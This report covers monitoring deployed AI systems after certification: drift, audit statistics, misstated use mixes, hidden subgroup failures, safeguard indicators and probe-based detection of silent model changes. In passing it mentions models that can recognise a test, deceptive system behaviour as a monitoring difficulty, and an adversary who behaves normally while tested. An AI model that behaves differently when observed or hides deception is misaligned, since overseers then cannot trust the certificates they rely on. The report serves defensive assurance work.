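# Continuous resilience signalling: monitoring whether a deployed AI system still behaves as certified

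## What a continuous resilience signal is and why a certificate needs one

Continuous resilience signalling means measuring an AI system repeatedly after its release and reporting the results so that outsiders can judge whether the system still behaves as it did when it was certified. The term is not established, and the practice has no agreed standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this work post-deployment monitoring. In EU law it is post-market monitoring, and AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, publishes a guideline on it. Engineers who assemble safety arguments for whole systems tend to call it continuous assurance.

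### What a certificate covers

Certifying an AI system means testing it against stated requirements and vouching for the result to people who did not see the tests. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) classes the testing as conformity assessment, the process of showing that a product meets the relevant requirements before it reaches the market, and describes certification as one way of communicating the outcome.

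People use a deployed system, which is a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, safeguards and serving software. The system's configuration is the exact recorded versions and settings of all these parts. A certified claim is a checkable statement about one configuration, with a failure threshold, a confidence level, a scope of use and an expiry date. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes a formal version of such a claim.

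Suppose a city council runs an assistant that answers questions about housing benefit. A tester asks it 1,000 questions, counts 20 wrong answers, and concludes with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 3%. That conclusion applies only to the configuration and set of questions tested, on the day of the test.

People rely on such results for much longer. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, and accepts the result as evidence for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether a result stays true that long for language models that organisations rent from a provider. In September 2025, Facchini gave four models a startup pitch and asked whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name and university varied, so a systematic difference in the money offered would point to the founder's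 profile as the cause. Facchini repeated the test in September and October 2026, for 248,400 calls in all.

By then the providers had retired two of the four models, and a third was no longer available through the access route that the audit had used. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. All 16 model runs, old and new, showed the preference. A report that such models favour elite degrees would therefore still be right a year later, but a number reported for a named model would not. The prompts of the two years match byte for byte, but the 2025 run did not log which version of GPT-4.1 the provider served, so Facchini offers a change on the provider's side as an interpretation.

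In *AI Maintenance*, Chen and Das (2023) compared the upkeep of AI models to that of cars, with regular inspections, warning lights and a new certificate after a repair. The comparison works well for scheduled checks but less well for checks prompted by a change. A car owner usually knows when a mechanic has replaced the brakes, but an organisation that rents a model may not know when the model has changed. The providers' notice periods that Facchini examined ranged from zero to six months, and in the two cases that could be checked, the provider had missed its own deadline.

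### Four reasons why the result ages

A certificate can go out of date even while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. One cause is drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, in the right answers to them, or in the system's own behaviour. Attackers can also make a certificate out of date without any drift.

Users and their inputs change. The council tests its assistant on routine queries, and then a wave of evictions brings in urgent ones. If the assistant fails on 1% of routine questions and 11% of urgent ones, its overall failure rate is 2% when a tenth of the questions are urgent and 5% when four tenths are. The second rate exceeds the certified limit of 3%, even though the assistant handles each kind of question as well as before. Only the use mix, the shares of different kinds of task, has changed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems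 with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), which covers machines such as autonomous vehicles and drones, adds that a shift in inputs need not make a system unsafe but can invalidate the measurements that justified a safety threshold, in which case nobody knows whether the system is safe.

The right answers change too. In April the government raises the benefit rate, and the assistant goes on quoting last year's figure. Its answers are identical to those it gave when it was tested, so a check that looks only for changes in behaviour would miss the error.

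The third cause is a change to the system or the software that serves it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces weeks of complaints about the company's coding assistant to three changes. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, one introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and one added a limit on the length of answers to the standing instructions. Outside software that called the same models directly through the company's programming interface (API) was unaffected. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the length limit, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one test. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes similar trouble in 2025, caused by faults in serving infrastructure. Users began complaining in early August, and the company opened an investigation late that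 month.

The company published an explanation in both episodes, but customers often get none. Buyers of ordinary software deliberately adopt a new version, while *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers of hosted models update weights, safety policies and infrastructure behind an unchanged address. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name, which the provider could redirect to newer versions. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Pinning the version helps, but not completely. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tracked a pinned model version from June to August, during which it began refusing two veterinary questions. One component of the measured bias halved while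 a neighbouring one did not change, so a single average could have hidden the shift.

Older certification schemes have not solved the problem of frequent releases either. The Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. *SoK* (2026), a study of the scheme, observes that when a vendor ships a new build every week, an evaluation lasting months certifies an outdated one. The study finds no workable way to certify either the process that produces the builds or a small core that does not change.

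Finally, attackers can find new methods after a system is certified. For example, a wording that makes the council's assistant disclose another tenant's file might begin to circulate online a month after certification. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that when researchers tested image classifiers on a wider range of attacks than their defences had prepared for, the best defence kept 3.3% accuracy against the worst attack. The figure is old and concerns altered images, so it gives no estimate for today's language models, but their defences can fail in the same way. An attacker can also wait until the test is over. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) analyses an adversary who leaves the system's observed behaviour unchanged during the test and still has access after the certificate is issued. A finite test before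 release cannot rule out that risk, however many cases it includes.

### Robustness and resilience

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, gives different definitions of robustness and resilience, which people often treat as synonyms. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. It describes a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected events or changes, decline safely when decline is unavoidable, and return to normal function afterwards. Applied to a certificate, resilience is the ability to keep certified behaviour under changed conditions or attack, and to restore it after a failure.

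Dai and colleagues give the difference a mathematical form. Let the set of attacks known to the attacker grow over time, and let a new attack appear at time *t′*. A resilient defence then has to meet four conditions:

- on attacks known before *t′*, the error stays at or below a limit δₖ;
- on the new attack, the error may rise, but only to a looser limit δᵤ;
- within a short time Δt, an updated model brings the error on the new attack down to δₖ as well;
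- on ordinary inputs, the error stays below a further limit throughout.

On this account, robustness is resilience at a single moment. A test before release can estimate the first condition and the last, and it can approximate the second by withholding some attacks from the defenders. The recovery time Δt is harder to estimate because it depends on how fast people notice an attack, repair the system and release the repair, so evidence for it has to come from real incidents or drills. A certificate with no follow-up therefore provides little evidence about the recovery half of resilience.

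### Monitoring data and a signal

Most operators of AI systems already collect error logs, response times, complaints and thumbs-down clicks. The UK government guide describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating, and these data cover only the measuring. If the council's dashboard shows that complaints rose from 180 last week to 214 this week, a tenant or a regulator still cannot tell whether the certificate holds, because more people may have used the assistant, or the complaints may be about the benefit rules rather than the assistant.

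A resilience signal is a regularly updated report on whether the certified claim still holds and how uncertain that finding is. The council's signal might read, "On 1 June, configuration 14 gave wrong answers to fewer than 3 in 100 routine tenant questions, at 95% confidence." Anyone can compare that sentence with the certificate, and an auditor can try to refute it. Besides "holds" and "fails", the signal needs a third outcome, "unknown", for when the inputs have changed so much that the old measurements no longer apply, as in the case that Zheng and colleagues describe. The operator then needs new evidence before reporting that the claim holds or fails.

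### What NIST's survey found

The broadest official survey of the field is NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026). It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 outside specialists, and the third had 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. The report groups monitoring into six categories and finds that validated methods, best practices and common terms are all still immature.

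| Category | What people measure | A difficulty the survey records |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Detecting drift and falling performance |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Quality and transparency in people's dealings with the system | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they intend |
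| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Detecting deceptive behaviour by the system |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | A complex and changing set of policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, including on human flourishing | Defining measures of benefit to people |

A resilience signal draws mainly on the functionality and security rows. It also needs the operational row to detect changes in serving software, and the human factors row to detect changes in the mix of uses.

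The survey records what practitioners find difficult, but it does not test any method or estimate how often monitoring fails. Its literature search stopped in June 2025, though later work gives little reason to think the field has settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new certification. *R-BED* (2026), a November framework for continuous assurance, describes its monitoring protocol as a proposal and its thresholds as illustrative.

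Three of the barriers that Rao and colleagues describe bear directly on a signal. The first is detecting drift. Workshop participants asked how to tell that a model has gone stale, and what baseline and size of deviation should prompt a review. These questions are hard to settle because, after release, known right answers come late, cost a lot, or never arrive. Without them, an operator can see that the questions put to the model have changed but not whether its answers have got worse.

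The second barrier is visibility, because developers, hosts and deployers each hold only part of the information. Developers may not know how people use the model unless the deployer tells them, and deployers cannot look inside the model. Activity logs would help, but they may contain personal data that nobody can lawfully share without consent. Some employees also use personal accounts to ask AI services work questions, and their employer cannot see that use.

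Incentives are another barrier. Participants said that customers have to want monitoring before a vendor will build it, that companies gain little by reporting incidents, and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. One asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when so many compliance failures occur. I think this is the most serious of the three barriers to a signal, because better statistics cannot remove it. The organisation best placed to measure the system is usually the one that loses money if the result is bad.

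Participants also asked whether "continuous" is meant literally. In the literature, it mostly is not. *R-BED* separates constant monitoring from reviews on fixed dates, scheduled attempts to break the system's controls, and reassessment after a specific event, and does not require every test to be rerun all the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* ties the frequency of checks to the speed of change, with automated monitoring of the API's behaviour, a review after each release, and a deep assessment once or twice a year for matters that change slowly, such as a company's governance. This seems the sensible reading, but its weak point is that the review after each release works only if someone announces the release.

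### From claim to report

A resilience signal must connect a claim to a measurement, a comparison, a decision and a report, in that order. For the council's assistant, the claim on the certificate is that fewer than 3 in 100 answers are wrong for a named configuration and a stated kind of question. The measurement must cover the system tenants use, with its current prompts and safeguards, and be made under realistic conditions, because some models can recognise a test.

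Monitoring compares the new figure with the certified threshold. Comparing it only with the previous week's figure can miss a gradual decline. For example, a failure rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week reaches the 3% limit after ten weeks without any large weekly increase.

The decision depends on what people agreed beforehand. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was often unclear what anyone planned to do when monitoring found an anomaly. The council could keep the assistant running, restrict it to routine questions, or replace it with a fallback, such as human staff or an earlier version. The council then reports to those who relied on the certificate, giving the date, configuration, result, uncertainty and any action taken. If it completes the first four links but doesn't report the outcome, its tenants still have only the original certificate to rely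 on.

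## Defining the certified claim and choosing what to measure

A certificate can serve as the basis for a resilience signal only if later measurements could prove its claim wrong. "The assistant handles refunds safely" does not qualify, because two people could read the same records and disagree on whether it is true. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) ask that any reliability claim be backed by a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence for the system actually in use.

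An invented online shop has an AI assistant that handles 10,000 refund requests a day. The assistant reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and then pays, refuses, or refers the request to staff. The shop wants to certify that fewer than 1% of requests end in an unauthorised refund, meaning a payment that its written policy does not allow. An auditor picks 628 requests at random, compares each outcome with the policy, and finds two unauthorised refunds, so the assistant passes.

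Even this short claim involves choices. The shop counts failures per request. If only half of all requests lead to a payment, 1% of requests is 2% of payments, so a competitor that used the same assistant but counted per payment would report twice the failure rate. The limit also allows almost 100 unauthorised refunds a day. An assistant that refused everyone would score perfectly, so the shop will need other measures too.

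### The parts of the claim

*Conformance as a Distribution* (John deVadoss, October 2026) formally defines a certified claim. The table applies the definition's main parts to the refund assistant.

| Part of the claim | Refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Recorded versions of the model, prompt, refund policy, payment tools and spending limits |
| Declared use mix | 90% routine returns, 10% disputed requests |
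| Failure threshold | Under 1% of requests end in an unauthorised refund |
| Certification level | At most a 5% chance that a system at or above the threshold passes |
| Monitoring level | At most a 5% chance of a false alarm before the claim expires |
| Horizon | 900,000 requests, or about 90 days |
| Fallback | Human refund staff |
| Withdrawal rule | Staff take over after an alarm, a configuration mismatch or expiry |

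The configuration is stored as a digest, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the recorded files. Changing one word of the prompt changes the digest, so anyone can check whether the certified version is still running. This works less well for a rented model, because the shop can compute a digest of its own prompt but not of the provider's weights. The check would miss an unannounced change like the one Facchini suspected in GPT-4.1. deVadoss concedes that such a check catches only mismatches in what the operator has declared.

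The certification and monitoring levels limit opposite errors. A strict certification level protects customers and the public from a bad system that passed its audit by luck, while a strict monitoring level protects the shop from having to withdraw a good one. The horizon is measured in requests instead of days, so the certificate would run out faster over a busy Christmas than in a quiet February. The definition also includes a set of permitted policies, the operating rules that the shop may use under the claim.

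No statistical method can supply the threshold. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want a public authority to set it before any testing. They compare it to a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents at the permitted speed in exchange for mobility. Once the threshold and the input conditions are on record, a second tester can repeat the test and confirm or refute the certificate. Their scheme covers random variation in inputs but excludes deliberate attacks. That is a large exclusion for a system that pays out money, and a certificate for a refund system should state whether it covers fraud attempts.

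The scope of use is the hardest part to write down. Engineers in aviation and the car industry call it the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system should work safely. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, explain that experts can often list the range of each condition, such as speed or altitude, but struggle to describe how the conditions interact. They derive the domain from recorded data instead. Each recorded situation becomes an anchor, and a new situation gets a score between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each anchor. To combine the scores, they subtract each one from 1, multiply the results, and subtract that product from 1, so scores of 0.5 and 0.4 for two anchors give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. A situation counts as inside the domain if its combined score reaches a calibrated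 threshold.

The method was tested on synthetic data and on an aviation case, where numbers describe the conditions. A shop could similarly describe its conditions by order value and days since purchase. A customer's free-text message has no such obvious scale, so the best available scope for a language system is probably a written list of request types that includes an explicit "none of these".

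### Certificates that last and claims that lapse

Many certification schemes treat a product as conforming until somebody changes it. deVadoss puts the EU AI Act in this group because it requires a provider to assess a high-risk system before sale, attach the CE mark, and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. On this reading, the Act contains no confidence level or expiry date.

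Some certificates do expire. The text on the European Commission's *Article 44* page limits certificates from notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some high-risk systems, to four or five years, depending on the type of system. A notified body can also suspend or withdraw a certificate when a system no longer meets the requirements. But four years is a long time for a configuration that may change every week, and the article doesn't attach a confidence level to the certificate. The rules also don't yet apply to the systems most like this one. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, an amendment of July 2026 postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, to 2 December 2027.

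Sources also differ on what counts as a change. The European Commission's *Recital 128* lists a new operating system or software architecture among the changes that may require a fresh assessment. The Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release, if the provider planned those changes at the first assessment. deVadoss would treat any change to the digest as a substantial modification. This rule is easy to check, but a shop would lose its certificate for correcting a typing error in its prompt. A workable claim probably needs a list of permitted changes, each with the test that the shop must repeat afterwards.

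Private certifiers already retest more often. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, in 2025. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the certificate is valid for 12 months and requires technical testing at least every three months. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recognises certified companies in its registry. Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

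The scheme does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent, tools and data flows the auditor examines. If a certificate covers "the agent" and gives no version, a buyer cannot tell whether it applies to the product on offer. Zeltser also describes a conflict of interest, because the company that writes the framework runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified vendors. Its founders reply that they would bear the losses if a certified agent failed.

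### What two failures in 628 cases establish

Two failures in 628 is a rate of 0.32%, well below 1%, but the true rate could be higher if the auditor drew an unusually good sample. The exact binomial upper bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, allows for this. It is the highest the true failure rate could be before a result this good became too unlikely.

Suppose the true rate is *b* and the auditor examines *n* independent cases. The chance of seeing at most *k* failures is

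P(at most *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* = 0, 1, …, *k*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases from *n*. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is the largest *b* for which this chance is still at least 5%. With no failures the sum has a single term, (1 − *b*)ⁿ, and the bound becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For a limit of 1%, an audit with no failures needs 299 cases, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is 0.0495 while 0.99²⁹⁸ is just above 0.05. The auditor needs 473 cases if there is one failure and 628 if there are two. The refund assistant only just passed, because a third failure would have pushed the bound over 1%.

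A shop might prefer the smallest plan, 299 cases, but a small audit is more likely than a large one to fail a good system. The next table shows the chance of passing under each plan for three true failure rates, all below the limit.

| Audited cases | Failures allowed | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.3% | True rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 41% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 59% | 32% |
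| 628 | 2 | 97% | 71% | 39% |

Under every plan, a system with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most about a 5% chance of passing. The extra cases in the larger plans mainly improve the chance that an honest shop with a good assistant will pass. Even with 628 cases, a system with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, fails the audit more often than it passes.

The auditor must choose the plan before looking at any results. Suppose the auditor starts with 299 cases, extends the audit to 473 after one failure, and extends it again to 628 after a second. Each stage looks like a proper 95% test, but a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% now has three chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to 9.3%. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, solve this by dividing the permitted error among the planned verdicts in advance. The same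 problem arises whenever a withdrawn system is resubmitted, so certifiers need an error budget for the whole series of audits.

Choi and colleagues use the bound to judge training procedures, and their experiment shows why an average is a poor substitute. They trained nine language models on four amounts of data each, giving 36 procedures, and ran each procedure 59 times. A procedure was meant to reach a required score in at least nine runs out of ten. Twenty-seven procedures would have passed if judged by their average score, but 15 of them missed the required score in more than a tenth of their runs. Nine procedures passed under the exact bound, and none of those 15 were among them. Three procedures that failed only three to five of their 59 runs also did not pass, though they may well have been good enough.

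Choi and colleagues label such results "not established", a phrase that might appear on a drug label about a medicine's safety for children. If somebody retests the refund assistant on a new sample of 628 requests, up to two failures would support the claim again, and 12 or more would show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is above 1%. Three to 11 failures would establish neither, so a resilience signal should report "unknown".

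The bound assumes that cases are independent, but real failures can depart from simple models. Pan and colleagues analysed how often self-driving cars left autonomous mode during tests in California. After allowing for mileage and trend, they found that the monthly counts varied about twice as much as a simple random process would predict for Waymo, and about three times as much for Pony AI. Once the analysis accounted for this extra variation, Waymo's apparent improvement was no longer distinguishable from noise. Drawing requests at random protects the auditor's estimate for the period sampled, even if the failures came in bursts, but not against a burst of fraud the following month.

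In practice, sampling alone will not certify a failure probability as low as one in a billion. Levy and Perl discuss that limit, borrowed from aviation, in a proof of concept for certifying an emergency braking system. They propose Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. For the refund claim, the inequality would require 14,979 clean cases, where the exact bound needs 299. For one in a billion at 99% confidence, it would require about 2 × 10¹⁸.

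### How a favourable use mix flatters the result

The audit result depends on which requests the auditor sees. Suppose the assistant pays wrongly on 0.1% of routine returns and 2.5% of disputed requests, such as claims that a parcel never arrived. With the declared mix of 90% routine and 10% disputed requests, the overall error rate is 0.34%. If disputed requests make up 40% of actual use, the rate is 1.06% and the claim is false.

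This assistant would pass about 4% of the time if the auditor sampled according to the true mix, but 64% of the time if the auditor trusted the declared mix. The shop's declaration therefore raises its chance of passing by a factor of 17 without any change to the software.

deVadoss proposes to make the misstatement expensive. After release, an outside party observes which kinds of request arrive and charges the shop according to how badly its declaration predicted them. The quadratic score does this as follows. For each request, take the declared share of every category, subtract 1 from the share of the category that occurred, square the results and add them up. Under the 90/10 declaration, a routine return scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and a disputed request scores 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. With a true mix of 60/40, the average is 0.66. An honest 60/40 declaration would average 0.48, and no other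 declaration averages less.

Let *V* be the value of the certificate to the shop and λ the weight of the penalty. The false declaration raises the chance of passing by 0.60, which is worth 0.60*V* to the shop, and adds 0.18λ in penalties. The shop therefore no longer gains by lying once λ is more than about 3.35 times *V*.

A smaller lie can still benefit the shop under that penalty. If it declares 39% disputed requests instead of 40%, it gains about 0.0045*V* and loses only 0.0002λ, because the penalty grows with the square of the error while the gain grows roughly in proportion to the error. deVadoss proves that, in general, no finite penalty removes this incentive. The penalty still limits how much extra failure a lie can conceal. This limit is inversely proportional to the square root of λ, so quadrupling λ halves it.

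deVadoss simulated 500 imaginary deployments, each with eight kinds of task. In 421 of them the true failure rate was above the limit, and when misstatement was free, these obtained a certificate anyway about 46% of the time. With a penalty weight of ten times the certificate's value, the figure fell to 0.2%, about the same as under honest declaration. The regulator would therefore be buying a limit on concealed failures, which may be all it needs. deVadoss tested the idea only in simulation, though, and it has practical weaknesses. Somebody independent must see the live requests and sort them into categories. The score cannot register a change within a category, for instance if disputed requests become harder while their share stays at 10%. It also charges an honest shop whose customers changed their habits after the declaration. A sealed audit, drawn secretly from live requests, would avoid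 relying on the declaration at all, but it too requires access to live use.

### What an average can hide

Suppose 1% of the shop's customers write in Polish, and the assistant misreads the policy in that language. It pays wrongly on 20% of their requests and on 0.15% of all others. The overall rate of wrong payments is 0.35%, so the assistant has a 63% chance of passing the audit. Anyone who discovers the weakness can exploit it by writing in Polish.

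A larger general audit is even more likely to miss a high failure rate in a small group. In one of deVadoss's calculations, a group that accounts for 1% of use fails at three times the permitted rate, while everybody else is well below it. The system passes an audit of 400 cases 85% of the time and an audit of 1,600 cases almost always, because the larger sample estimates the average failure rate more precisely and that average is within the permitted rate.

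The 628 audited requests would include about six in Polish. Even if the assistant handled all six correctly, the exact upper bound on its failure rate for Polish requests would still be 39%. A separate claim for this group, at the same 1% limit, needs at least 299 Polish cases with no failure. Since one request in 100 is in Polish, an auditor who samples from all requests would have to examine about 29,900 to find that many. In general, if a group makes up a share *m* of requests, the auditor must examine about 1/*m* times as many requests as the group's claim needs.

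The auditor needs to review that many cases only if they cannot tell beforehand who belongs to the group. Language is easy to detect automatically, so the auditor could search the 29,900 requests the shop receives in three days and review only the 299 in Polish. The full number applies to groups that the records do not identify, such as customers with a disability, because somebody may have to examine each case, or ask the customer, to learn whether it belongs. Collecting that information also creates privacy problems.

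Each group needs more cases when there are more groups to judge. If the auditor issues separate verdicts on 20 groups and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing any of them, each group needs 597 clean cases instead of 299. The auditor should also name the groups before the test, because otherwise the shop can draw the boundaries afterwards so that every group passes.

Choi and colleagues suggest stating a separate required score for each group and counting any missed score as a failure. For the refund assistant, a sensible certificate would list the few groups for which a failure matters most, with a separate result for each, and state that it guarantees only the average for everyone else.

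### Choosing the indicators

The shop has to measure more than its main claim, because an assistant that refuses every customer would also never pay an unauthorised refund. Pan and colleagues call mean task success the least informative measure, because it doesn't show how the system reached its result, how often people used it, or how serious the failures were. They propose six dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability, safety, recoverability and governability. For monitoring one deployed system, five indicators cover most of these dimensions.

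| Indicator | What the shop counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Task failures | Valid refunds refused or underpaid | Audited requests |
| Safety behaviour | Unauthorised refunds and leaks of customer data, by severity | Audited requests |
| Attack resistance | Attacks that obtain money or data | Attempted attacks |
| Working safeguards | Forbidden payments that the payment check blocks | Forbidden payments that testers submit |
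| Time to detect and recover | Hours from first failure to alarm, and from alarm to normal service | Incidents and drills |

The last column needs as much care as the others. In the Californian data, Pan and colleagues found that manufacturers rank differently by the total number of times their cars left autonomous mode than by the number per mile. Similarly, 40 unauthorised refunds in a week are hard to interpret without the number of requests.

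*Task failures* should include unstable behaviour. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each test task five times and scored how consistently a system succeeded or failed. If *p* is the share of successful runs, the score for a task is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes or five failures score 1, while three successes out of five score only 0.04. An assistant that approves a valid request on Monday and refuses the same request on Tuesday has the same 50% average success rate as one that always approves the same half of valid requests and refuses the rest, but staff can plan around the second assistant. Handing a doubtful case to a person should not count as a failure, although the shop needs to track how often it happens.

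*Safety behaviour* concerns harm the assistant does while completing a task, even if the final answer is right. For example, it might refund the correct amount after opening another customer's file. Rabanser and colleagues examined full records of simulated customer-service conversations with models released up to mid-2026. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and newer models committed fewer violations. However, the cleaned version of that test has only 26 tasks, and no violations on 26 independent tasks would show only that the violation rate is below about 11%. Tests of this size can reveal which failures to look for but are too small to support a 1% claim.

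*Attack resistance* needs its own measurement because ordinary requests contain few serious attacks. A shop's assistant might go a month without encountering a skilled fraudster, even if any skilled fraudster could fool it. The score also depends on how hard the attackers try, so it needs to be reported with a description of the attacks.

*Working safeguards* can hide a decline in the model, and a safeguard can also fail without visibly changing the outcome. Suppose the assistant attempts a forbidden payment on 3% of requests and a separate payment check blocks 90% of these attempts. The rate of unauthorised refunds is then 0.3%. If a new model version doubles the attempts, the rate rises to 0.6%, which is still within the claim, but the shop now relies on the check to block twice as many payments. If a software update then disables the check, the rate jumps to 6%, or 600 wrong payments a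 day. The shop would have had a warning if it had counted attempts and blocks separately. Testers can also regularly submit forbidden payments to confirm that the check still works.

*Time to detect and recover* measures the part of resilience that a test before release mostly misses. If a new trick raises the failure rate to 5%, the shop makes 500 unauthorised refunds a day until somebody stops it. Stopping it after one day instead of ten prevents 4,500 of them. Real incidents are too rare to give a steady figure, so the shop also needs drills. It should report the slowest drill as well as the average.

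### One score or a profile

A single number is easy for buyers to compare across products, for managers to plot on a chart, and to refer to in a contract. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues combined their measures of consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall score, and used it to show that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of new models. That trend would have been hard to see in their 12 separate measures. A combined score also reduces false alarms. If the shop watches five independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Cutting each indicator's chance to 1% lowers the overall chance to about 5%, but the monitor then takes longer to detect a real decline.

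A combined score can hide a drop in one area behind gains in others. Suppose the refund assistant scores 90 for tasks, 98 for safety, 95 for attack resistance, 97 for safeguards and 80 for recovery, an average of 92. Six months later, tasks has risen to 96 and recovery to 94, attack resistance has fallen to 75, and the other two scores are unchanged. The average is still 92, so somebody who reads only that figure would miss the drop in attack resistance.

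Weighting attack resistance more heavily would help in this case, but with any fixed set of weights, a large enough gain elsewhere can offset a loss. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because averaging would hide rare but severe failures, and they treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint. Their safety score still combines the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, subtracting the product of the two from 1. The score is 0.975 both when minor violations (severity 0.25) occur on 10% of tasks and when the most serious violations (severity 1) occur on 2.5%, though a shop would respond very differently to these two cases.

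The profile is better for certification, because a certificate is a promise about particular limits, and a good result on one indicator can't make up for a broken limit on another. The shop can still report a single overall result, with the separate results underneath: "holds" only if every indicator meets its own threshold, "fails" if the evidence shows that any indicator does not, and "unknown" otherwise. A combined score may appear beside them for comparing products, as long as it is never used to decide whether the certificate stands.

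## Testing for changed behaviour with repeated questions

The refund shop cannot use a digest to detect an unannounced change to its rented model, so it can do so only by questioning its assistant and comparing the answers with earlier ones. For this it needs a probe set, a fixed set of test questions that it asks the system repeatedly.

A check with a few probes is cheap enough to run every hour, but it can only detect that the answers have changed. Finding out which behaviour changed, and by how much, takes a larger test that costs too much to run all the time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project called DailyBench, which ran a standard benchmark on five language models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

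### Telling a change from chance

An unchanged model can answer the same question differently each time, so a difference in wording between March and April doesn't show that the model has changed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing at random among likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely token, but its answers can still vary. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini each prompt at least 20 times at temperature 0, and the number of different answers averaged 24% of the number of runs. At temperature 0.7 nearly every run gave a new answer. This count treats any difference in wording as a new answer, so it overstates how often the meaning changed. One source of the variation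 at temperature 0 is that servers process several customers' requests together, and the other requests slightly affect the arithmetic.

The shop therefore has to compare two sets of answers. Suppose it asks "Can I return opened headphones?" ten times in March and gets "yes" nine times, then asks ten times in April and gets "yes" only three times. To see whether chance could explain the gap, it can run a permutation test, which mixes the 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and repeats this many times. Only about 2% of the random splits produce a gap of six or more, so the assistant has probably changed.

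### Cheap checks that something changed

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared longer pieces of text. They gave a model 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles to continue, collected about ten continuations of each, and counted the positions at which two continuations had the same token. If the model is unchanged, old continuations resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other. In simulations the test usually detected watermarking and compressed weights (stored with fewer digits to save money). It also detected fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) more than half the time, even when those examples were computer code. A probe set can thus reveal a change even if none of its questions concern the subject of the new training.

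*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends a model the same prompts every few hours. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers lie close together. The monitor then takes twice the average distance between an old and a new answer, and subtracts the average distance among the old answers and the average distance among the new ones. The result is close to zero if nothing has changed. The monitor then applies a permutation test, along with a sequential test that combines evidence over time and can be checked after every round. In trials on models that the team hosted itself, the monitor detected a swapped model, a new version, compressed weights and different serving software in the first round of prompts after the change. A small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took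 18 rounds to detect.

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method for providers that return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to candidate tokens. They send the single letter "x", request one token, and average each candidate's log probability over several requests. This reveals more than the chosen token alone, because a candidate's probability can shift long before the chosen token changes. In experiments with small open models, the method detected fine-tuning on a single example. At GPT-4.1 prices, an hourly check would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

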